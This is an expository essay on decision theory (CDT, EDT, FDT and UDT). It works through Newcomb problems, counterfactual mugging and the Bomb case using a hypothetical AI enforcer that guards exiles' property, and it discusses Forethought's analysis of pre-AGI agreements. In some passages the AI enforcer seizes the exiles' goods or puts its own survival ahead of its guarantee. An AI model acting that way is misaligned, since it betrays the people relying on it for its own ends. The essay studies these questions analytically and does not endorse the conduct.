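Here E stands for expected value, *V* for the value of the outcome, *P* for the agent's probabilities and *G* for a graph of what depends on what. The *do* operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets a variable to a chosen value and changes only the things that depend on it.

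A CDT agent compares options by varying only its physical act, so an earlier prediction stays the same. An FDT agent varies the output of its decision procedure for the observation *x*, and accurate predictions of that output vary with it. The CDT agent also takes *x* as a fact and evaluates each act given that fact, whereas in the FDT formula *x* only identifies which output the agent is choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a form of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy at once, but they say that this makes no difference to the problems in their paper.

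The calculation for the transparent Newcomb problem shows what this does. Let *q* be the probability that the player would take both boxes on finding the second one empty. A player who follows FDT and sees the million in front of her values taking one box at 990,000 + 10*q* dollars and taking both at 10,010 + 990*q*. She would take the $1,000 if the second box were empty, so *q* is 1, and she takes one box because $990,010 is more than $11,000. She never doubts that the million is there, but when she imagines her procedure choosing both boxes, she imagines a situation in which the second box is probably empty.

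### Updateless decision theory

UDT also recommends paying. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes an AI's decision algorithm with source code S, which receives all its memories and sensory data as an input X and must return an output. Dai treats the world as a program that runs S. Since the world could be any of several programs, the algorithm keeps a list of candidates with a probability for each, and it never adjusts these probabilities in light of X. For each possible output, it estimates how all the programs would run if S returned that output on X, then returns the output with the highest expected utility. A program that never gives S the input X, and does not otherwise depend on the output, adds the same amount to every option's expected utility, so the algorithm can ignore it.

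The exile game can be written as a short program of this kind. It starts with the exiles' forecast of what S returns on the input "they have left". If the forecast is "keep", they leave, and the program then runs S on that input. The enforcer's answer therefore affects both whether the exiles leave and what happens to their property afterwards. Even after receiving the input "they have left", the enforcer considers both effects.

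Dai later found a fault in this version, now called UDT 1.0. The LessWrong entry illustrates it with an example in which someone shows the agent the result of a coin toss and offers a choice between $10 and $20, but pays only if the agent would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. UDT 1.0 chooses the best output for the input it has received and only estimates what it would have output for the other. If it thinks it more than two-thirds likely that it would have chosen $10 after the other result, it chooses $10 now. *UDT1.01*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, compares such an agent to a player who treats the moves of its alternate selves as independent of its own and does not team up with them. UDT 1.1 fixes the fault by choosing the best complete policy according to the prior and then following it for the input received, so it always takes $20. McAllister (2011),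 in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states both versions formally.

An enforcer could make the same mistake. Suppose a coin toss sends the exiles over either a northern or a southern pass, and they leave only if they predict that the enforcer would keep the guarantee at both. Their predictions are right nine times in ten. An enforcer that assumes it would seize in the south values keeping the guarantee in the north at 0.1 × (½ × 100 + ½ × 120) = 11 and seizing there at 0.1 × 120 = 12. It therefore seizes in the north, and the same reasoning leads it to seize in the south. An enforcer using UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and finds that keeping the guarantee at both passes is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90.

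The exiles also need the enforcer to keep choosing this way after they leave. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents keep their properties over time, and sketch some basic results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of UDT.

### Why rating policies is not enough

An enforcer that rates policies instead of single acts will not necessarily keep the guarantee, though the name "policy selection" suggests it will. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) show this in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. They draw each decision problem as a graph in which every variable has an extra node for the mechanism that produces it. The mechanism for a decision is the agent's decision rule, which fixes what the agent does after each observation, and an accurate predictor responds to this rule.

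An enforcer that compares rules but still conditions on having seen the exiles leave will seize, just as it would under CDT, because given that they have left, a rule of keeping is worth 100 and a rule of seizing is worth 120. Conditioning on the departure treats it as settled, so the choice of rule can no longer influence it. Likewise, once the traveller takes his arrival as given, a policy of paying costs $1,000 and a policy of refusing costs nothing. To act as it would have wanted to commit itself to act, an agent has to choose a rule and also stop conditioning on what it has observed. For this reason MacDermott and colleagues prefer to call the approach "updatelessness".

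Their framework yields six theories, which differ in how an agent calculates expected utility and whether it updates. The last column below extends their results to an enforcer whose exiles have left, assuming the exiles judged the enforcer's rule accurately. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the other player runs the same source code as the agent.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Exile game |
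|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate | Seize |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect | Seize |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate | Seize |
| EDT without updating | One box | One box | Cooperate | Keep |
| CDT without updating | One box | One box | Defect | Keep |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate | Keep |

CDT without updating recognises only physical causes, but it still keeps the guarantee if the exiles examined the enforcer before they left, because the enforcer's rule was then one of the causes of their forecast. In that case, the argument for keeping the guarantee does not depend on FDT's wider notion of dependence, which is the most disputed part of the theory. An agent does need that notion to cooperate with a twin, because in a physical model neither copy's rule affects the other's.

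MacDermott and colleagues also explain how to state such problems without contradiction. Suppose a predictor puts a million in the second box if she expects the player to take one box, and leaves it empty otherwise. A player who takes one box only when the million is missing would make every prediction false. The predictor can avoid this by predicting what the player would do on seeing one particular thing, such as a full box. The exiles naturally make the same kind of prediction when they ask what the enforcer would do if they left, which has an answer even if they stay.

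### How good the exiles' judgement has to be

Under the prior, a policy of keeping the guarantee is worth 100*p* to the enforcer and a policy of seizing is worth 120(1 − *p*). Keeping is better when 220*p* > 120, or *p* > 6/11 (about 0.55). If the exiles predict no better than a coin toss, seizing is better, since at *p* = 0.5 it is worth 60 and keeping is worth 50.

The threshold rises with the value of the property. If a successful seizure were worth *s* instead of 120, *p* would have to exceed *s*/(*s* + 100). If *s* were 900, the exiles would have to be right more than 90% of the time. So an enforcer that follows UDT or FDT does not keep promises unconditionally, and among exiles who judge it equally well, the richest are the most likely to lose what they own.

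These figures assume that the exiles make both kinds of mistake equally often. More generally, let *a* be the chance that they leave if the enforcer would keep the guarantee, and *b* the chance that they leave if it would seize them. Keeping the guarantee is better when 100*a* > 120*b*. Wary exiles can meet this condition even if they usually stay at home. For example, if they leave 30% of the time when the enforcer would keep the guarantee and 10% of the time when it wouldn't, keeping it is worth 30 and seizing them is worth 12. If the exiles would leave regardless of what they expected, the enforcer has no reason of this kind to keep its word.

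In the hitchhiker story, the lift corresponds to the exiles' peaceful departure, and death in the desert corresponds to a fight with people who stayed. Arriving in the city corresponds to the moment when the exiles are gone and weak. The $1,000 fare corresponds to the 20 that the enforcer gives up by keeping the guarantee, and the driver's skill at reading faces corresponds to *p*.

The cases differ in other respects. The traveller makes the promise and also keeps or breaks it, whereas here the ruler makes the promise and a machine carries it out, so the exiles can learn little from the ruler's face. The traveller's obligation ends when he pays, but a guarantee has no end date, so the 100 and the 120 have to cover everything that follows, and the exiles have to forecast the enforcer's conduct throughout. The driver loses $1,000 if she misjudges the traveller, but the exiles lose everything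 if they misjudge the enforcer, so they will probably lean towards staying.

The moral relationship also differs, because the driver rescues the traveller, while the ruler may be the reason the exiles are leaving. Gratitude may be why some people think the traveller should pay, but a ruler who drove people out is unlikely to feel it. UDT and FDT give gratitude no weight unless the agent values it. Under either theory, the case for keeping the guarantee depends on how 100*p* compares with 120(1 − *p*).

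### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz thinks that how an agent came to face a choice is generally irrelevant to which option is right. Suppose the man blackmailed over his secret could escape ruin with a single payment of $1, with no chance of a similar demand later. Under FDT, he should still refuse, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz replies: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." In the exile game, the exiles can likewise no longer refuse to leave. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

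One of FDT's defenders suggested in reply to Schwarz that "you" in the story might be only a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's forecast. Schwarz said he was sure that he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. A human can say that with some confidence, but an AI enforcer might not be able to if the exiles had tested it by running a copy and telling the copy that they had gone. Then even CDT could give the AI a reason to keep the guarantee, because if it were the copy, its answer would help cause the exiles' real departure.

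Schwarz also objects to what an agent must suppose under FDT. The agent imagines that FDT recommends a certain act, which changes what everybody who follows FDT would have done. In a case Schwarz calls Procreation, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having the child. Schwarz concludes that people who follow FDT have much worse lives in this situation than people who follow CDT. AI systems that build their own successors could literally face this choice. An enforcer might ruin itself to build a successor because it would not exist unless its predecessor, which used the same procedure, had done the same.

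Schwarz would measure a theory's success across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. Selfish agents who follow CDT generally do better on that test. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists often claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance. One of his examples is *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), which presented FDT in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

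Abram Demski, one of the researchers behind *Understanding Trust*, has defined the best decision theory as the one with the highest expected utility according to the prior for the problem at hand. The philosopher William MacAskill quotes this definition in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) and objects with a sandwich example. Suppose my prior was that I prefer avocado to hummus, but I have since tasted both and prefer hummus. The prior seems to favour avocado, though I should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that a policy can depend on what one learns. "Eat whichever I turn out to prefer" has higher expected utility under the prior than "eat avocado regardless". An updateless agent still uses information, and its choices differ from those of an updating agent only in special cases, such as when someone has predicted its response to the information.

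By this definition, keeping the guarantee is the better policy in the exile game whenever *p* is above 6/11. Schwarz and MacAskill could accept the calculation and still call it irrational to keep the guarantee once the exiles have left, since both judge acts separately from dispositions. MacAskill would apply CDT to both the disposition and the act, so it can be right to become the sort of person who pays the driver but wrong to pay.

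### The Bomb case

MacAskill's main objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each option will bring should choose the one with the highest utility. He thinks FDT violates this principle in a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb, which will slowly burn you to death if you take that box. The right one is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put a bomb in the left box if she predicted that you would take the right one. Otherwise, she left it empty. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying she had predicted that you would take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

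Under CDT and EDT, you pay $100 and live, while under FDT you take the bomb. If your procedure had output "left", the simulation would almost certainly have chosen left too, and there would have been no bomb and no $100 to pay.

The original story does not specify what the simulated person saw. If the simulation showed an empty left box, FDT allows you to take the right box when you see a bomb, because the predictor tested your response to something else. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) removes the ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what you would do on seeing the bomb. In that version, FDT recommends the left box despite the bomb.

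The sharper form also works with exiles. Before leaving, the exiles predict what the enforcer would do if it found a weapon hidden among their goods and set to destroy the enforcer within the day. They bring the weapon if they expect the enforcer to break the guarantee and seize the goods. If they expect it to keep the guarantee even then, they leave unarmed, and the enforcer gets its usual 100. In this case, the enforcer finds the weapon. Seizing the goods would disarm the weapon and leave the enforcer with 90 after losses in the struggle. If it keeps the guarantee, it will be destroyed, an outcome it values at −10,000.

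If the exiles err only once in a trillion trillion cases, a policy of keeping the guarantee even after finding a weapon is worth almost exactly 100, and a policy of seizing the weapon is worth almost exactly 90. Under UDT and FDT, an enforcer who finds a weapon should therefore leave it alone and be destroyed, although an enforcer with this policy would almost never find one.

Defenders of FDT accept the verdict. Demski compares the person facing the bomb to a gambler who took a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, lost, and now calls the bet foolish. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) also answers MacAskill's case, and *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that critics forget that the problem stipulates subjunctive dependence between the agent and the predictor. But the gambler cannot take back his bet, whereas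 the enforcer can still seize the weapon. To persuade someone who finds this difference decisive, a defender has to show that the enforcer should still act on the prior, and the small chance of ending up in this situation does not show that by itself.

One reply under MacAskill's essay goes further and concedes that UDT can't represent one kind of selfishness, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". If the predictor simulated someone looking at a bomb, a person who sees one can't tell whether he is the simulation. Someone who cares only about himself would take the right box, because he has nothing to lose if he is simulated but would burn if he is real and takes the left. The reply treats this as a real problem for applying UDT to humans but not to AI systems, which it sees no point in giving such values. An enforcer that valued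 an outcome for the world, and its own survival only as a means to that outcome, would fit UDT better than a frightened person does.

The verdict also depends heavily on the predictor's accuracy. If the exiles predict correctly nine times in ten, keeping the guarantee despite the weapon is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10,000 = −910 by the prior, while seizing the goods is worth 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 100 = 91. Under UDT and FDT, the enforcer should then protect itself. With these payoffs, it should sacrifice itself only if the exiles err less than about once in a thousand cases. If they are less accurate, the best policy is to keep the guarantee in ordinary circumstances but break it when keeping it would be fatal.

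### Reasoning from a false supposition

FDT requires reasoning from logically impossible suppositions, which philosophers call counterpossibles, and nobody has a settled account of how to do this. If a procedure outputs "keep" for a given input, it does so as a matter of logic, just as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. To evaluate seizing, the enforcer has to imagine that the same procedure outputs "seize" for that input. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. Their formula works only if someone supplies a graph showing what depends on the procedure's output, and they say learning that graph from observation is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

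Schwarz explains why the problem is hard. When mathematicians suppose something false in a proof by contradiction, they accept whatever follows from it. If the enforcer did the same, it could conclude both that the exiles would stay if it seized and that they would leave, because anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Its probabilities would also stop obeying the ordinary rules, because it would stay certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out. It is also unclear how much else should change under the supposition, such as the procedure's outputs for other problems.

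MacAskill adds a puzzle about what counts as the same procedure. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the minus sign means the same there as it does here, the calculator computes something different from ours, but if its users read the sign the other way round, it computes the same sums in another notation. MacAskill believes there is no deeper fact about which reading is correct, and so no fact about whether a predictor is running your algorithm.

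Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians can reason sensibly about unproved conjectures, and people are fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them. Demski takes the gap more seriously but doubts that any rival theory avoids it. CDT also needs someone to supply a causal graph, and an agent that is itself a computer program may be able to prove things about its own choices under any theory. But Pearl has explained how to learn CDT's graph from observation and experiment, while MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would learn the graph that FDT needs.

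UDT has the same gap in its "mathematical intuition" subroutine, which Dai's algorithm uses to estimate what would follow from each output. Dai presents the subroutine as a stand-in for a solution that did not yet exist. Some alternatives avoid false suppositions altogether. Schwarz asks why an agent should not just suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, since that supposition could be true. MacDermott and colleagues think that EDT without updating is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since it needs only ordinary conditional probabilities.

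The exile game stipulates how well the exiles' forecasts match the enforcer's policy, so none of this affects the 6/11 threshold. An actual enforcer would have to work out that connection for itself. MacAskill observes that a predictor may succeed without modelling anyone's reasoning. If Scots tended to take one box and English people tended to take both, the predictor would only need to know where a player came from. He thinks that FDT, on its most natural reading, would treat the match between prediction and choice as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. Demski replies that such a pattern usually has a cause, which may create some dependence. If a tenth of Scots choose as they do because of a fairy tale they read as children, imagining a different choice by one of them means imagining a different choice by the others too. But he grants that a link this weak might not change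 the prediction.

Most exiles would have to judge an enforcer by things like its past conduct or the reputation of the company that built it. An enforcer that followed FDT might conclude that such exiles had never modelled its reasoning, and so take their property.

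## How policy selection handles counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, the agent pays for a benefit it never receives. By contrast, a traveller who pays the driver is alive because he is the sort of person who pays, and an enforcer that keeps its guarantee has already gained from the exiles' peaceful departure. Counterfactual mugging comes from Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong post of the same name (*Counterfactual Mugging*, 2009). A reader there pointed out that someone named Korff had devised much the same puzzle by 2007.

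Omega, a being that never lies and predicts people accurately, has tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, and Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 after tails. You had no warning, so you could not have committed in advance, and you will never meet Omega again. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly every branch of the quantum "many worlds", so you can't count on copies of you in other branches receiving the money.

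Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Under UDT and FDT you therefore pay, even though you know the coin landed tails. Under CDT you keep the money, because paying causes only the loss of $100. Under EDT you also keep it, because paying is no evidence of a reward once you know the coin landed tails.

Omega doesn't have to be infallible for paying to be the better policy. If it predicts correctly with probability *p*, whatever your policy, the expected value under the prior is 5,000*p* − 50 dollars for paying and 5,000(1 − *p*) dollars for refusing. Paying is better when *p* exceeds 0.505.

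### Dai's program

Wei Dai used the problem as his first example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He swaps the sides of the coin, so that Omega asks for money after heads. His program takes the result of the toss as its input and starts the AI with a balance of $100. After heads, the program runs the AI's algorithm S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". After tails, it runs Omega's prediction procedure, which forecasts what S would return on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the forecast is "give $100". With an accurate Omega, the balances are:

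| What S returns on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Keep $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The difference between the averages is the same $4,950.

S keeps the tails column even after receiving the input "heads", because Omega's forecast in the tails run depends on what S would return if asked for money. An agent that updated would drop that column. As in the exile game, S also has to estimate how closely the forecast matches its answer.

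An algorithm like this can still learn. In Dai's next example, an AI watches someone draw balls from an urn that starts with five red and five white, and before each draw it states the probability of red. It scores best on average, over all possible orders of draws, by stating the proportion of red balls left in the urn, which is also the answer ordinary updating gives.

### Why paying Omega is harder to defend

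If the driver is a good judge of character, people who would refuse to pay hardly ever reach the city. Omega, however, asks for $100 after tails whatever it has predicted, so refusers face the request as often as payers do, and each time they end up $100 richer than a payer would. A defender of paying can tell the traveller that his willingness to pay got him out of the desert, but she can tell Omega's victim only that he would have been rich if the coin had landed heads.

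*Two Types of Updatelessness* calls cases like the hitchhiker "all-upside" and cases like counterfactual mugging "mixed-upside". In a mixed-upside case, the benefit goes to the agent in some other possible situation. Policy selection covers both kinds automatically, but the essay suggests that a theory could handle all-upside cases more objectively, while mixed-upside cases need "more messiness and compromise". Someone could therefore accept the argument for keeping the guarantee in the exile game and still refuse to pay Omega.

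Readers of *Counterfactual Mugging* looked for a less exotic version. In one, a company comes to your door with the last two of its hundred $100 lottery tickets, one of which must win $10,000. You are out, so a friend buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100. Most people would probably repay him. But other readers noted that, unlike Omega, the friend will deal with you again and might have given you the prize even if you were the sort of person who wouldn't have repaid him.

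A card game in *Embedded Agency* (2019) avoids both complications. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to the other player. She loses more money the more confident that player is that her card is high, so she would like to show a low card. But if she always showed low cards, hiding a card would reveal that it was high. To keep high cards secret, she must also hide low ones, and each time she does, she loses money for the sake of a high card she knows she didn't draw. *Embedded Agency* treats the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging, though the game requires only an opponent who knows Alice's habits, not a superhuman being.

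A symmetrical version of Nesov's problem makes the case for paying look stronger. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid after the other result. People who consider each result separately keep their $100 and gain nothing, whereas people who pay after both results always end up $9,900 ahead. So an agent can be certain to do worse if it ignores what it would have done in the other outcome. But the payers here receive the $10,000, so the example doesn't settle whether to pay in Nesov's original, where people who pay get nothing in return.

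Another reader proposed No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose the prior probability of meeting No-mega is *n*, and that you otherwise meet Omega. Paying Omega is then worth 4,950(1 − *n*) dollars as a policy and refusing is worth 10,000*n*, so paying is better only if *n* is below about 0.33. Once Omega has appeared in front of them, most people would consider No-mega far less likely than that. But an updateless agent has to use the probabilities it assigned before Omega appeared, and those may not favor Omega. UDT's recommendation to pay therefore depends on a prior in which beings that reward payers are likely enough compared with beings that reward refusers.

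### Reasons to pay without an earlier commitment

*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, a 2023 essay, discusses what could motivate someone who isn't already updateless to act as UDT recommends. One possibility is that they make a general commitment to do whatever they would have wanted to promise. This gives them a reason to pay in later counterfactual muggings, but not if Omega approaches them before they have made the commitment. In that case, the essay's other three motivations might still persuade them to pay.

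A person might pay because they care about what happens in the world where the coin landed heads, whether or not they think that world exists. If a dollar in that world matters to them *w* times as much as a dollar in this one, paying is worthwhile when 10,000*w* > 100, so a weight of just over 1% is enough.

This works under EDT, but not under orthodox CDT, because paying in one outcome can't cause anything in the other. It also depends entirely on what the payer values. A decision theorist can't show that someone who cares only about what actually happens is making a mistake. If Omega had used a mathematical fact instead of a coin, the other outcome would not be a possible world, and according to the essay, it is nonsensical to care about impossible worlds.

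The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in an interview transcribed as *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, describes a related reason for being kind to people with different values: each side could have been in the other's position. A victorious faction that thought this way about the people it had defeated would care about their welfare, or the welfare of the exiles it might have been, so seizing their property would be worth less to it.

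Omega might make its prediction by simulating you, in which case you can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulation. Suppose Omega runs one simulation after heads and none after tails, and you think you are equally likely to be real or simulated. If you are real, paying loses you $100. If you are simulated, paying causes Omega to give the real you $10,000. So even under CDT, paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, provided the simulated you cares how much money the real you has.

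In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) investigated how far this idea extends by looking for reasonable beliefs about who and where one is that would make CDT agree with the policy one would have chosen in advance. In one of their examples, the predictor in Newcomb's problem is only 75% accurate. They model her as tossing a coin to decide whether to simulate the player or fill the opaque box at random. The player's chance of being the simulation is then a quarter or a third, depending on one's position in an established dispute about such probabilities. Either is high enough for CDT to recommend taking only the opaque box, since doing so in the simulation is worth a million dollars and doing so in reality forgoes only a thousand.

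Cooper and colleagues prove that CDT always allows the best advance policy if the other party's conduct varies smoothly with the agent's own policy, though it may allow worse policies too. They also find cases where that conduct changes abruptly and no reasonable theory of the agent's beliefs can always make CDT's choices match the best advance policy. A rival that would spare you only if your chance of sparing it were above an exact threshold would produce such a jump.

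The statistician Radford Neal limits the argument further in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). Neal argues that nobody could predict people almost perfectly without simulating their thoughts. If consciousness depends on how something functions, the simulated person would be conscious and unable to tell that they were simulated, and CDT would then recommend taking one box. But a merely good predictor can rely on statistical patterns, so a player facing one has no reason to suspect that they are a simulation, and Neal thinks they should take both boxes. By the same reasoning, you should refuse to pay an Omega that uses only statistics and is right 80% of the time, although paying is the better policy by the prior whenever Omega's accuracy is above 50.5%.

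*Disentangling four motivations* raises other difficulties. If Omega tells a simulated person that the coin landed tails when it really landed heads, Omega has lied, which contradicts the story. Simulating a very capable AI in full would take a lot of computation, and a simulation that used less might answer differently. Omega could also simulate a version of the agent with other goals. To predict an AI that makes paperclips, for example, it could simulate the same algorithm with a desire for staplers, and neither version would have a reason to make the other richer.

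Christiano is more open to the idea than many. He imagines standing at the cash machine in the hitchhiker story and wondering whether he is "inside the head of someone reasoning about me". He thinks this disagreement is more about facts than decision theory.

Someone might also reject updating on the grounds that every theory that updates gives unacceptable advice somewhere. CDT takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and EDT gives in to certain kinds of blackmail. Theories that update also need an account of how likely an agent was to find itself in its present situation. Some of these accounts, when combined with CDT or EDT, allow a "Dutch book", a series of bets that the agent accepts but is certain to lose money on overall. The essay finds most of the support for UDT in these problems.

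*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues against this step. It says the Dutch-book objections rest on a pragmatist view, on which beliefs are reasonable only if they lead to actions that meet the standards of decision theory. On another view, evidence can support a belief even if betting on it turns out badly, so the losses don't show that updating is a mistake.

Refusing to update can also lose you money. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a case in which you pay Omega, and it returns a week later with the same request, based on the same coin toss. By your prior, the chance of heads is still one half, so the calculation hasn't changed. If Omega returned every week for a year and you kept paying, you would hand over $5,200 on a single toss that you knew you had lost. *Embedded Agency* adds that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self could have foreseen every situation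 that might arise.

None of these reasons would persuade someone who cares only about what actually happens, is confident that they are real, and sees nothing wrong with updating. For such a person, Nesov's problem supports policy selection much less strongly than the hitchhiker problem does.

### A pact between factions that don't know who will win

Nesov's problem is relevant to guarantees that people agree on before anyone knows who will rule. Suppose two factions with equal chances of winning compete for control of a state. They agree beforehand that the winner will let the losers leave with 20 of the 100 units of wealth at stake. Each faction's utility is the square root of the wealth it ends up with, so each extra unit matters less than the one before. Without the pact, the winner takes everything, and each faction's expected utility is ½ × √100 = 5. If both would honour the pact, each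 faction's expected utility is ½ × √80 + ½ × √20, or about 6.71.

The factions gain from the pact because they dislike risk. Each expects 50 units with or without it, so they would gain nothing if they valued every unit equally. A faction with more than about an 81% chance of winning does better without the pact and might decline to sign.

Once a faction has won, keeping the pact gives it √80, or about 8.94, and seizing everything gives it 10. If the losers are too weak to resist, the winner gains nothing by persuading them to go quietly, and it is in much the same position as someone whom Omega has asked for $100. The pact was a good bet, but the winner already knows that it won't be the one to leave with 20 units.

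There is no Omega in this story, however. In Nesov's problem, a reliable predictor pays you in the other outcome because of what you would do in this one. In the pact, the only party that could reward you in the other outcome is your rival, which would have just won and would be making its own choice. The value of your policy before the contest therefore depends on the rival's policy as well:

| | Rival would honour the pact | Rival would seize |
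|---|---|---|
| You would honour the pact | 6.71 | 4.47 |
| You would seize | 7.24 | 5.00 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma even when judged by the prior. An enforcer that ignores its knowledge of who won will still seize if it takes the rival's conduct as given. MacDermott and colleagues point out that giving up updating changes nothing in any game where each player makes a single decision without observing anything first. Choosing policies before the contest is such a game.

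The argument for honouring the pact works only if the rival's conduct depends on your policy. Let *r* be the probability that the rival would honour the pact if you would, and *t* the probability that the rival would honour it if you would seize. A policy of honouring the pact lowers your utility by 10 − 8.94 = 1.06 if you win and raises your expected utility by 4.47(*r* − *t*) if you lose. Since winning and losing are equally likely, honouring the pact is the better policy when *r* exceeds *t* by more than about 0.24.

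A dependence of that size could arise if each faction examined the other's enforcer before the contest and designed its own to reciprocate. Even CDT without updating could then recommend honouring the pact, as it recommends keeping the guarantee when the exiles have examined the enforcer. If the two enforcers were copies of the same AI model with no contact between them, recommending the pact would require FDT, or EDT without updating, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Two human factions with different leaders and doctrines might have neither kind of link.

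A rival could also take Omega's role. After winning, it could run a copy of your enforcer, tell the copy that your side had won, and spare you only if the copy chose to spare the rival. But the rival would need a reason to follow that rule once it had won, and it would give up as much by honouring the pact as you would.

Real pacts often benefit the winner too. Suppose the factions would fight to the end and destroy 30 of the 100 units unless they had a pact both sides could trust. A winner whose rival had trusted it would have 80 units after honouring the pact, compared with only 70 if its rival had distrusted it. The case for honouring the pact would then no longer rest on an outcome that never happened, because the winner would have profited from its rival's trust, much as the enforcer profits when the exiles leave.

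### Agreements made before an AI takeoff

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies the same idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very rapid AI progress. The paper argues that some agreements are possible only while the parties don't know how things will turn out, just as you can insure a house against lightning only before it is struck.

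The paper's main example is a deal between the United States and China. Each controls 10 units of resources and has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take nearly everything. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Forethought assumes that each country's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so every tenfold increase adds the same utility. The gamble's expected utility is then ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, the same as that of a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each country 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

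If one side's chance of winning is *p*, the resources left over after giving each side just enough to make it indifferent to the gamble are:

10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*))

This surplus is 9,800 at even odds, 6,016 when one side has a 90% chance and 879 when it has a 99% chance. Both sides would accept an even split as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance. Forethought also shows that waiting reduces the surplus on average. If both sides are rational and share the same information, neither can expect the odds to move in a particular direction. But the surplus falls more when the odds move away from even than it rises when they move the same amount toward even. The weaker side has more to lose from delay, though it can offer the stronger side a larger share for signing early.

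Forethought also sees moral advantages. A world with two powers would be less vulnerable to one autocrat's values, and people could compare the two systems. But early agreements require people to make enormous decisions before they understand them. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth in the 1990s, most sold them almost at once for very little. Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can commit, perhaps to 10% of their eventual claim, and allowing a trusted future AI model to void agreements that were clearly unwise when people made them.

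Forethought accepts that signing a deal does not ensure that the parties will keep it. A side that is confident it can take most resources by defecting has a strong selfish reason to do so, and neither sanctions nor a damaged reputation will matter much to it. Readers raised the same worry, and one commented on a shorter version of the paper, Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, that history is full of powerful parties that broke earlier deals.

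The paper considers several remedies:

- **Balanced growth.** Both sides expand in step, so that each can retaliate against small violations. This requires each side to see what the other has, and no single violation can be decisive. One side might still build the crucial technology in secret.
- **Staged agreements.** The parties could cover only the next 20 years or so and then renegotiate. But they might race for a stronger bargaining position as the date approached, and whichever side was ahead by then would get better terms.
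- **Self-commitment.** Each side could hand authority to AI systems that would retaliate against a violation even when retaliating no longer served any purpose, or that would damage their own side if it defected. The other side would have to verify what those systems would really do.
- **A joint enforcer.** The two powers could build an impartial military under the control of AI systems bound to the agreement, or merge some of their functions so that neither could manage without the other.

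Forethought is unsure whether these remedies would work for such large stakes, but is more hopeful than not. Except perhaps for staged agreements, they work by penalising or preventing defection. Policy selection might make them less necessary, and with stakes like these a weak link between the two sides' decisions would be enough to favour honouring an even split. A winner that honours the split gives up 4 − 3.70 = 0.30 in utility, while a loser whose rival honours it gains 3.70. If each side is equally likely to win, honouring the split is the better policy when it makes the rival at least about eight percentage points more likely to do the same. In the pact between the factions, the threshold was 24 points, because the losers there had less to gain relative to what the winner gave up.

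## Keeping the promise out of resolution or honour

Policy selection gives the enforcer a reason to keep its word only when other people's conduct depends on what it would do. Some philosophers have looked for another reason in the plan the enforcer adopted when it gave the guarantee. The enforcer may also simply value keeping its promises.

### Resolute choice

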